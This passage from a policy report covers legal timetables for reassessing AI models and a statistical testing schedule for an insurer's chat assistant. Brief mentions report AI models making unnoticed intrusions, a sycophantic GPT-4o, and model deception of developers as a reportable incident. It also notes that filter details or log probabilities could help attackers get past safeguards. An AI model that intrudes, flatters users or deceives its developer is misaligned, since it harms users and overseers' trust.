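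The yearly review in Measure 1.3 covers the company's methods, not a single model. The company must check whether it followed its own framework and whether the framework still suits how the company expects to develop and sell models over the next 12 months. A serious incident, a weakened safeguard or a material change in a model's abilities can bring the review forward.

The event triggers depend on the monitoring in Measure 3.5, because a provider can't react to something it hasn't noticed. The measure sets no dates. Suggested sources of information include user feedback, rewards for reporting faults, and public forums. The provider must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed. The provider generally can't delay the evaluators' findings by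 more than 30 business days.

Measure 7.6 gives five examples of events that can undermine the case for accepting the risk:

1. A condition that the provider named in the original report has come true.
2. The model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially, for example through further training, new tools or more computation per answer.
3. People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
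4. A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
5. New developments cast doubt on the earlier tests or have materially improved the methods of testing.

Under the fourth example, OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records, could have been a trigger for every signatory with a similar model. The fifth covers cases where nobody has updated the model but the old assessment no longer holds. The Code therefore has event triggers for some of the changes where fixed dates seem most useful, and it keeps a fixed date as well.

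A provider can skip the six-monthly report if the model has not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an assessed one for every systemic risk. The first exception applies only if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting "have not changed", but only a *material* change in these calls for an immediate update. On a literal reading, a change too small to need an immediate update still makes the six-monthly report due. That report can therefore cover a series of small changes, none of which would require an update on its own.

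### New tools four months after release

Suppose a provider releases a model on 1 March, with a full assessment and a Model Report, and wants to let it operate a web browser from 1 July. If the provider's framework lists new tools as a trigger point, it first runs light tests. It then has to decide whether the change is material. The European Commission's text gives "access to additional tools" as an example of how a material change can happen. A model that can fill in forms and download files can also do much more harm than one that only writes text.

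If the change is material, the provider must finish a full assessment and update the report before customers get the browser, because the change is deliberate. It can reuse any parts of the March assessment that still hold, such as the analysis of how well the weights are protected from theft. But it will probably need new tests of the model's ability to attack computer systems, and the Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. To launch on 1 July, the provider would have to start by about the beginning of June.

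The provider must give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it internally. It can take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it has sent the office an interim report with the main reasons for going ahead. The extension applies only to submitting the report, so the provider must still complete the assessment before the launch.

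The July report also appears to restart the six-month period, so the next report would be due around 1 January instead of 1 September. In the earlier calculation, restarting the period was the more efficient form of the mixed policy because it avoids repeating a recent review.

If the new tool were only a calculator, the provider could reasonably decide that the change wasn't material and launch it without a new assessment. The provider would then have to send the AI Office a report by 1 September, unless another exception applied.

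The rules are looser if a customer adds the tool. If many deployers connected the model to browsers through their own software, the third example in Measure 7.6 could require an update, but only within a "reasonable" time after the provider became aware of this. The Code places no duties on the deployers. It also does not cover changes that make the service worse without affecting systemic risk, such as one that leaves the insurer's assistant misreading policies.

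### Substantial modification in the AI Act

The AI Act has a separate rule for high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants, scoring borrowers, and setting prices for life and health insurance. The provider of such a system must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before putting it into use, and again after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The Act sets no date for repeating the assessment if nothing has changed.

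Changes that a system makes by learning after release don't count if the provider specified them in advance and documented them. The exception resembles the FDA's change plans for medical devices.

The rule applies mainly to the company responsible for the finished system, which is often not the company that trained the model. A deployer can become responsible if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on one. An assistant that answers questions about burst pipes would probably not be high-risk. But if the insurer used the same API to build a tool that prices health insurance, the insurer would be the provider of a high-risk system.

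The definition doesn't specify whose changes count. If the model's provider moved an alias to a new model and the insurer's prices became less accurate, the insurer might have to repeat its assessment because of an update it had neither made nor heard about. Pinning a version reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. In May 2026, EU bodies reached a political agreement to delay the Act, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

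### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

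A developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and a system card can serve as the report. The law doesn't define a substantial modification, but each large developer must explain in its published framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

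SB 53 also requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and reports, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. These summaries are confidential, but they could give the state regular information about unreleased models. However, the law does not specify how often the developer must carry out the assessments.

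SB 53's more important effect on timing may be indirect, because it requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. A developer that commits to testing every six months in its framework and misses a test breaks the law and can face a civil penalty. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to promise only "regular" testing, because that promise is much harder to break.

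New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The bill legislators passed in June required a yearly review of each large developer's safety protocol to account for changes in its models' capabilities and in industry practice. Under the terms announced at the signing, large developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws face political risk because the Trump administration has tried to preempt state regulation of AI.

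### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The deadlines for reporting incidents are much shorter than those for reassessment.

| Rule | Event | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after the provider learns of its model's involvement |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |
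| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery |
| RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred |

Under the EU Code, the provider must then send further information at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

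All the deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so they don't shorten the time it takes to notice one. Anthropic found the first three intrusions by its models on 24 July 2026, about three months after the earliest of them. If the intrusions counted as serious cybersecurity breaches under the EU Code, the first report would have been due around 29 July.

SB 53 would probably not have required a report. It defines a critical safety incident as one that involves death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage), or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. Anthropic's accounts of the intrusions describe none of these. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o would not have met the definition either.

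Reporting an incident is different from reassessing the system. Measure 7.6 of the EU Code connects the two, while SB 53 lets developers decide in their frameworks whether an incident should lead to new tests.

### Colorado's repealed rule

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) came closer than any other American AI law to the mixed policy. It applied to systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as those on hiring, lending or housing. A deployer had to assess the risk of unlawful discrimination at least once a year and within 90 days after any "intentional and substantial modification" became available. Such a modification was a deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination.

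The 90-day limit was generous. With four material changes a year, as assumed earlier, yearly assessments alone would be out of date 75% of the time. If a deployer also learned of every change and reassessed 90 days after each one, its assessment would still be out of date a little under half the time.

A deployer might also not have learned of a change in time. The developer had to update its public statement about its systems within 90 days of modifying one, so the update could have appeared on about the day the deployer's own assessment was due.

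The law never took effect. Legislators had moved its start to 30 June 2026, but Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), omits both the yearly assessment and the one after a modification. Davis Wright Tremaine, another law firm, reports in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that critics called the original law overly complex and burdensome.

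The new law instead requires developers to notify deployers of "material updates" within a reasonable time. The definition covers changes to software, model parameters and default settings if the developer knows or should know that they are likely to materially affect the system's output or performance in its intended use. Bug fixes and routine maintenance count only if they have such an effect. Developers can use public release notes to give notice if they also tell each deployer directly that the notes exist. They must keep version identifiers and changelogs for at least three years.

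Such notices would make event triggers much more useful to customers, who otherwise rarely hear about changes. Colorado requires the notices but does not require deployers to act on them.

Many API customers won't get a notice, because the duty applies only where the developer marketed, configured or sold the system for use in such decisions. It may not cover a company that offers a general-purpose model and forbids this use in its terms. Insurers that comply with Colorado's own rules on algorithms are also largely exempt.

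The duties are due to begin on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly's record of the bill, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned that a lawsuit by xAI could delay them. A federal court had barred the state's attorney general from enforcing the old law or any replacement for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction.

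### Bank supervisors and model risk

Banks have long used statistical models for tasks such as estimating how likely a borrower is to default, and they often buy these models from vendors who keep the details secret. In guidance issued in 2011, US supervisors combined fixed dates with an event trigger by telling banks to review each model at least once a year and to validate material changes.

The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued on 17 April 2026, replaced the 2011 text and sets no fixed interval for validation. The timing now depends on factors such as the model's purpose and how often and how extensively it changes. Banks should generally validate a model before first using it and do further analysis before using it for something new. Between validations, they monitor whether the model still performs as expected and compare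 its predictions with what happened. If a model estimated that 2% of a group of borrowers would default and 5% did, the bank has a reason to review it even if the vendor has reported no change.

Under the guidance, banks should validate and monitor a vendor's product even if the vendor does not share its code, data or methods. API customers are in much the same position. However, the agencies excluded generative AI and AI agents because these are new and changing quickly, so the guidance does not cover a bank's chat assistant. Even where the guidance applies, supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), said that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI.

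The change is some evidence that fixed dates can cause unnecessary work. In 2025, the OCC had already told community banks that its guidance did not require yearly validation, which suggests that some thought it did. But the agencies say they revised the guidance to tailor the work to each bank's risks, based on 15 years of supervision and comments from the industry. They don't report how often yearly reviews found problems that monitoring had missed. Bank supervisors also need a fixed date less because their examiners can go into a bank and ask to see its models and records, while few AI regulators have comparable access.

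### The dispute over six-monthly reports

*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, objected to the EU Code's fixed dates while experts were drafting the Code. It argued that reporting every six months on whether a framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it is "not risk-based" and would divert safety engineers and researchers into writing redundant documents. It proposed that companies instead report on updates to their frameworks according to risk, and update their Model Reports when a model's risk profile shifts significantly.

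The final Code moved partly in this direction. Framework reviews became yearly, and the six-monthly duty now applies only to Model Reports for a company's most capable models, with the three exceptions. Under the Code, companies also need not repeat parts of an assessment that still hold.

The concern about staff time is legitimate. Even if a company runs all its evaluations at the same time, two rounds of 20 business days each take about 40 of the roughly 250 working days in a year. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval for a similar reason. If neither the model nor the methods for testing it have changed, regulators will learn very little from another full report.

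The best argument for fixed dates is that a regulator can enforce them without inside knowledge. If the last report arrived on 1 March and another is due within six months, the AI Office can tell on 2 September that it is late. Under the alternative in the position paper, a missing report could mean that the risk hasn't shifted, that the company hasn't noticed a shift, or that it has noticed and decided the shift wasn't significant. To tell these apart, the AI Office would need the company's test results and internal discussions, and would have to know when to ask for them.

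Even that might not be enough, since METR had unusual access to Anthropic's evidence and still could not determine whether the company's models had crossed a threshold. But a regulator that checks only whether a report is on time will accept a weak one.

The exceptions in the final Code make the date harder to enforce. Measure 7.6 doesn't require a company to tell the AI Office that it is relying on one, so a missing report could again mean either that an exception applies or that the company failed to report. The AI Office can easily see whether a more capable model came out within a month, but it can't see from outside whether an existing model has stayed the same. It can ask for the records of key decisions that signatories have to keep. A simpler solution would be a short statement every six months that names the exception and lists all changes to the model since the last report. Writing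 it would take little of the safety staff's time, and the AI Office could compare it with the company's public changelog.

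## What can a deployer or outside evaluator do without the provider's records?

Regulators can demand a provider's records, but deployers and outside evaluators have only the API, the provider's public notices and whatever they have saved. These are enough to schedule useful tests, as long as someone decides beforehand how many questions to ask and which results should stop the service.

### What a pinned version leaves open

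OpenAI's *API Overview* tells customers to expect behaviour to change between snapshots, and recommends pinning a version and running their own evaluations. Customers need to do both because the software around a pinned model can still change.

A pinned version also expires. According to *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a case study of a commercial question-answering system, the cycle of retirement and replacement repeats about every 12 months. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 exactly a year after the date in its name, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 14 months.

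Many deployers switch models too late. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined open-source applications and found that in four out of five migrations, the old model was already unavailable. The share was higher when the provider had given less notice, and the failures were often silent. Commercial deployers could do better, since open-source projects may have nobody assigned to read retirement emails. Deployers can also automate checks for retiring models. OpenAI includes a shutdown date field in each model's API record, and Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model, which would reveal a forgotten program that still calls an old version.

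Deployers can also cause drift themselves. *OpenAI Responses API changes models’ behavior* describes fine-tuned models that gave different answers through OpenAI's Responses API than through its Completions API. One model did so every time at a temperature of zero, so chance was not the cause. The researchers suspect that the newer API encodes prompts differently, but only OpenAI knows whether it does. A deployer that updates a software library could switch APIs in the same way without noticing, then blame the provider for the result. Deployers should therefore save the full request, the settings, the API used and the model name that the server returns. Facchini's audit of GPT-4.1 was harder to interpret because the records from the first run lacked that name.

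### *Test Before You Deploy*

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose a scheme for deployers who can't see the provider's changes. It has three components:

1. A production contract lists what the model must do, with a measurable threshold for each requirement.
2. A regression suite groups test prompts by what could go wrong, scores each group separately, and records the model name and time of every run.
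3. A compatibility gate compares each group's score with the contract. If a score is too low, the gate blocks the update until somebody has reviewed it.

The example contract for a coding assistant requires a pass rate above 95% on database tasks, valid formatting in every structured output, and no security violations.

Chishti and colleagues tried out the contracts and grouped tests on a small scale. They wrote 25 prompts in three groups and ran each one by hand three to five times on seven Claude models. Database and login code held up well across models, but structured output did not. For example, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. A single overall score could have hidden this pattern. The automatic gate remains a proposal, and they admit that they chose their thresholds by intuition.

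The trial provides little evidence about silent changes, because it mostly compared openly different models and used Anthropic's web interface, which does not show exact version names. In one case, a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. Chishti and colleagues suspect a change in the infrastructure, but chance could also explain it, since a model that fails a test one time in five will still pass it five times in a row about a third of the time. At 95% confidence, five clean runs can't even rule out a failure rate of 45%, while about 300 would rule out a rate above 1%. A contract that requires perfect formatting therefore needs far more than five runs.

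The gate can't block a change that the provider makes without notice, and neither can a change plan approved in advance. The deployer then needs a way to stop or restrict the service. The scheme includes switching to a fallback, but doesn't specify who may order the switch.

### Tests that researchers have evaluated

A new version can score higher overall and still break answers that customers rely on. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied updates to small open-weight models. On one set of programming problems, the old models solved between 43 and 125, and each update broke 10 to 17 of those solutions. Sheng and Lu looked for a signal that would predict which answers would break. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, and changes in the probability of the answer helped more often on hard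 mathematics and code, but no signal worked everywhere. Most of the signals also require access that closed APIs don't give, so a deployer has to find the broken answers by testing.

The tests should include behavior the deployer never asked for. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that performance fell in 22.9% of cases. Drops of more than 20% were almost twice as common for requirements the prompt did not state. For example, GPT-4o's August 2024 version was 14% less likely than the May version to mention customer support information. A deployer can add these requirements to its prompt, but the models met each one less reliably as the prompt listed more.

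*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compare two versions efficiently. The tester asks both versions the same questions and looks only at flips, the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the versions are equally good, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Suppose 20 answers flip and 15 of them get worse. A fair coin gives at least 15 heads in 20 tosses only 2% of the time, so the new version is probably worse.

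On about 25,000 questions, rerunning an unchanged Llama model or moving it to other hardware or software flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of the marks, with no significant loss of accuracy. Running its attention calculations at lower precision flipped 9.0% and lowered accuracy by 0.79 percentage points, which the test clearly detected. But another low-precision version flipped 8.7% with no loss of accuracy, so many flips do not by themselves mean that the model got worse. *RADE* (2026) proposes a similar measure for deployers, the share of requests whose type of outcome changes, such as from answering to passing the customer to a human. It likewise treats these changes as cases to inspect, not as failures.

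Questions whose answers never flip between right and wrong add cost but no information to this comparison. Kübler and colleagues ran one model ten times with some randomness and found that the answers to 5,604 of 12,032 questions never flipped. Dropping those questions would still have kept 86% to 89% of the flips caused by two real reductions in precision. A deployer should be careful with this shortcut, though, because a new safety filter may block a question that random noise never affects. The insurer should keep its questions about emergencies however stable the answers have been.

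*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to the usual pass and fail. If an agent needs an 85% success rate and succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, its true rate could plausibly be from 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive and the tester needs more runs. If the agent succeeds in 180 of 200 runs, it passes.

Bhardwaj also tried a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It needed 22 runs on average instead of 100, or 78% fewer. However, every run in the experiment succeeded, and the test would need more runs for an agent whose success rate was nearer the limit. Bhardwaj reported a detection rate of 86% for another method, which compares features such as the length and structure of runs. Some of those detections could be false alarms, because Bhardwaj had not yet introduced any known faults.

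### A schedule for the insurer's assistant

Suppose the insurer from the earlier examples wants to apply all this to its chat assistant. It could use the following schedule.

| Step | When | What the team does | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change alarm | Every hour | Runs the cheapest change test that the API supports | Minutes |
| Behaviour tests | After an alarm, an announced update, a change to the insurer's own software or a serious complaint | Asks 1,100 fixed questions | Same day |
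| Full review | After a confirmed failure in the behaviour tests | Tests with new questions and attacks, reads real conversations, and judges the risk again | Two weeks |
| Full review | Six months after the last full review | The same | Two weeks |

For the hourly alarm, tracking log probabilities is cheapest if the API returns them. Border inputs are the next cheapest if the API allows a temperature setting. If the API offers neither, as with GPT-6 Astra, the insurer can use the five random-choice questions that Miao and colleagues tested. At the prices they measured, hourly audits of 250 requests would cost about $26 to $420 a year, though daily audits may be enough.

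None of these alarms would detect a filter that affects only certain subjects, so the insurer also needs to monitor its real conversations. It planned to act when the share of refused requests changed by more than two percentage points in a week. If the assistant normally refuses 5% of requests and handles 2,000 a week, chance alone would cause a change that large about once in five years. With only 500 requests a week, it would happen about every seven weeks, so a smaller firm should use a wider limit or a longer period.

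The behaviour tests have three parts. The first consists of requests that the assistant should refuse, such as asking for another customer's address. Suppose it refused 98% of them at the last full review. How many does the insurer need in order to notice a fall to 95%? Bhardwaj gives the standard formula for two separate samples, with a 5% chance of a false failure and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall:

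n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.98 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.05) / 0.03² ≈ 461

The first bracket reflects the two error rates, the second measures how much the answers vary by chance, and the divisor is the square of the fall. The insurer needs 461 answers from before and 461 from after. Detecting a fall half as large would take roughly four times as many.

| Fall in the refusal rate | Answers needed from each version |
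|---|---|
| 98% to 90% | 106 |
| 98% to 94% | 294 |
| 98% to 95% | 461 |
| 98% to 96% | 897 |
| 98% to 97% | 3,011 |

The insurer needs fewer questions if it asks both versions the same ones and counts the marks that flip. When 5% of the marks flip and four out of five flips are for the worse, 350 to 400 questions are enough to detect the fall to 95%. A set of 500 leaves some margin and gives staff a simple rule. If the assistant answered 10 of the 500 requests wrongly at the last full review, 19 or more wrong answers now count as a significant fall.

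The second part is the insurer's existing set of 300 policy questions. If the assistant got 90% right last time, comparing its total scores from the two runs would reliably detect only a fall of about 7 percentage points or more. Comparing the results question by question would detect a fall of about 4.5 points if 10% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

The third part requires 300 claim records in a format that the insurer's other software reads. One invalid record is enough to fail, because if 1% of records were invalid, 95% of test runs would contain at least one.

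Bhardwaj paid between $0.0009 and $0.0033 per run for three commercial models on short tasks. At those prices, all 1,100 questions would cost about $1 to $4. The same tests would cost at least $5,500 for complex agents that cost $5 to $15 per run, so for those agents the insurer should start with a small sequential test. If the insurer uses a model to mark the policy answers, it also has to check that model's marks against human marks, as Li proposed.

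With a 5% chance of a false failure in each of the first two parts, ten rounds of testing a year would produce about one false failure. The insurer can avoid a needless full review by repeating the failed part with reserve questions. For refusals, with a reserve of 1,000 requests, the chance of two false failures in a row is about 1 in 400, and the two stages together still catch 81% of real falls to 95%. The developers also can't have tuned the prompt to reserve questions they have never seen. *RADE* similarly recommends testing each update on both a permanent set and a fresh one.

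At each full review, the insurer replaces the reserve and adds recent failures and newly published attacks to the permanent set. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) also advises rerunning the permanent set whenever the prompts, the search ranking or a large part of the document collection changes. For the insurer, a revised policy booklet can make an unchanged model give wrong answers.

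Even a good schedule leaves the assessment out of date some of the time. If a system has four material changes a year and the schedule's triggers lead to a review after half of them, the assessment would be out of date about 32% of the time, compared with 57% for six-monthly reviews alone. Delays would add a few percentage points.

### Who can halt the service

The duty manager in customer service should be able to switch off the assistant at any hour, without asking permission, and send customers to human staff. If a complaint suggests serious harm, such as a leak of another customer's data, the manager should do this before the tests run. After a weaker signal, such as an hourly alarm, the assistant can keep working while the team tests it. If the assistant fails one part of the tests, staff handle that type of request until the repeat test is finished.

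The product manager should not be able to overrule a halt. OpenAI and Anthropic both released changes despite some evidence of a problem, and an insurer's product team would face similar pressure. Only the person who signed the last full review, such as the head of risk, should be able to restart the service after a confirmed failure.

The insurer can also fall back on an older pinned version, if the provider still offers one. That would help if the fault is in the new weights, but the two versions may share the same router and filters, so a fault there could remain. Human staff are a safer fallback if enough are available. The insurer should practise a halt at every full review to check whether they are.

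An outside evaluator can run the hourly alarm and the behaviour tests too, but it has no customer complaints and can't stop the service. When an alarm sounds, it can mark its published results as out of date. The hourly requests may also keep it on the provider's list of active customers, who get retirement notices by email.

### What only the provider can supply

A complete change log would save customers much of this work and show them the cause of a change, which outside tests can't do. But providers have reasons to keep such a log private. A detailed description of a new safety filter could help attackers get past it, and details of the serving software could help competitors. Nebius told Chauvin and colleagues that it makes changes regularly, and its customers would probably stop reading a log that listed every one.

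But these reasons only justify leaving out details, so the provider can still record that a change happened. An entry such as "safety filters changed, 3 June" would give attackers very little information, and the insurer would still know to run its tests. If the provider is fixing a dangerous fault, it can publish the entry afterwards. Customers can't check that such a log is complete, so they would still need the alarm. If it went off on a day without an entry, they could ask the provider whether something had changed that day.

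Advance notice is harder to demand for urgent fixes, because customers would not want a known leak of private data to continue through a six-month notice period. Retiring a model to free up computers is rarely so urgent. A deployer that buys through an intermediary may get much less time. DigitalOcean emails customers 14 days before it retires a model, though for models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI it may adjust the timing to the developer's schedule. Fourteen days is barely long enough for the insurer's full review and leaves no time to fix any problems it finds.

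Cost is the main obstacle to keeping old versions available. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones, and acknowledges that researchers then lose access to them for comparative studies. It has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to make past models available again. *Deprecation notice* gives reliability and simpler model selection as OpenAI's reasons for a round of retirements in 2026. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity to customers who want to keep using a model after its shutdown date, but a small deployer or a university group may not be able to afford it.

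Testers need only limited access to retired models, though. If a provider ran each one at low priority for one day a month, deployers and evaluators could compare it with its replacement on questions they had not thought of before it retired. The fallback that Sheng and Lu tried, in which the deployer sends risky requests back to the old model, would need more than this because the old model must always be available.

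Returning log probabilities takes little extra computation, since the model calculates them anyway. Providers are more likely to object on security grounds, because they can help a competitor train a copy of the model and can show an attacker how close a forbidden request came to succeeding. A provider could reduce both risks by returning log probabilities only for one-token answers and limiting each customer to a few dozen requests a day, which would still cover the 24 needed for hourly tracking.
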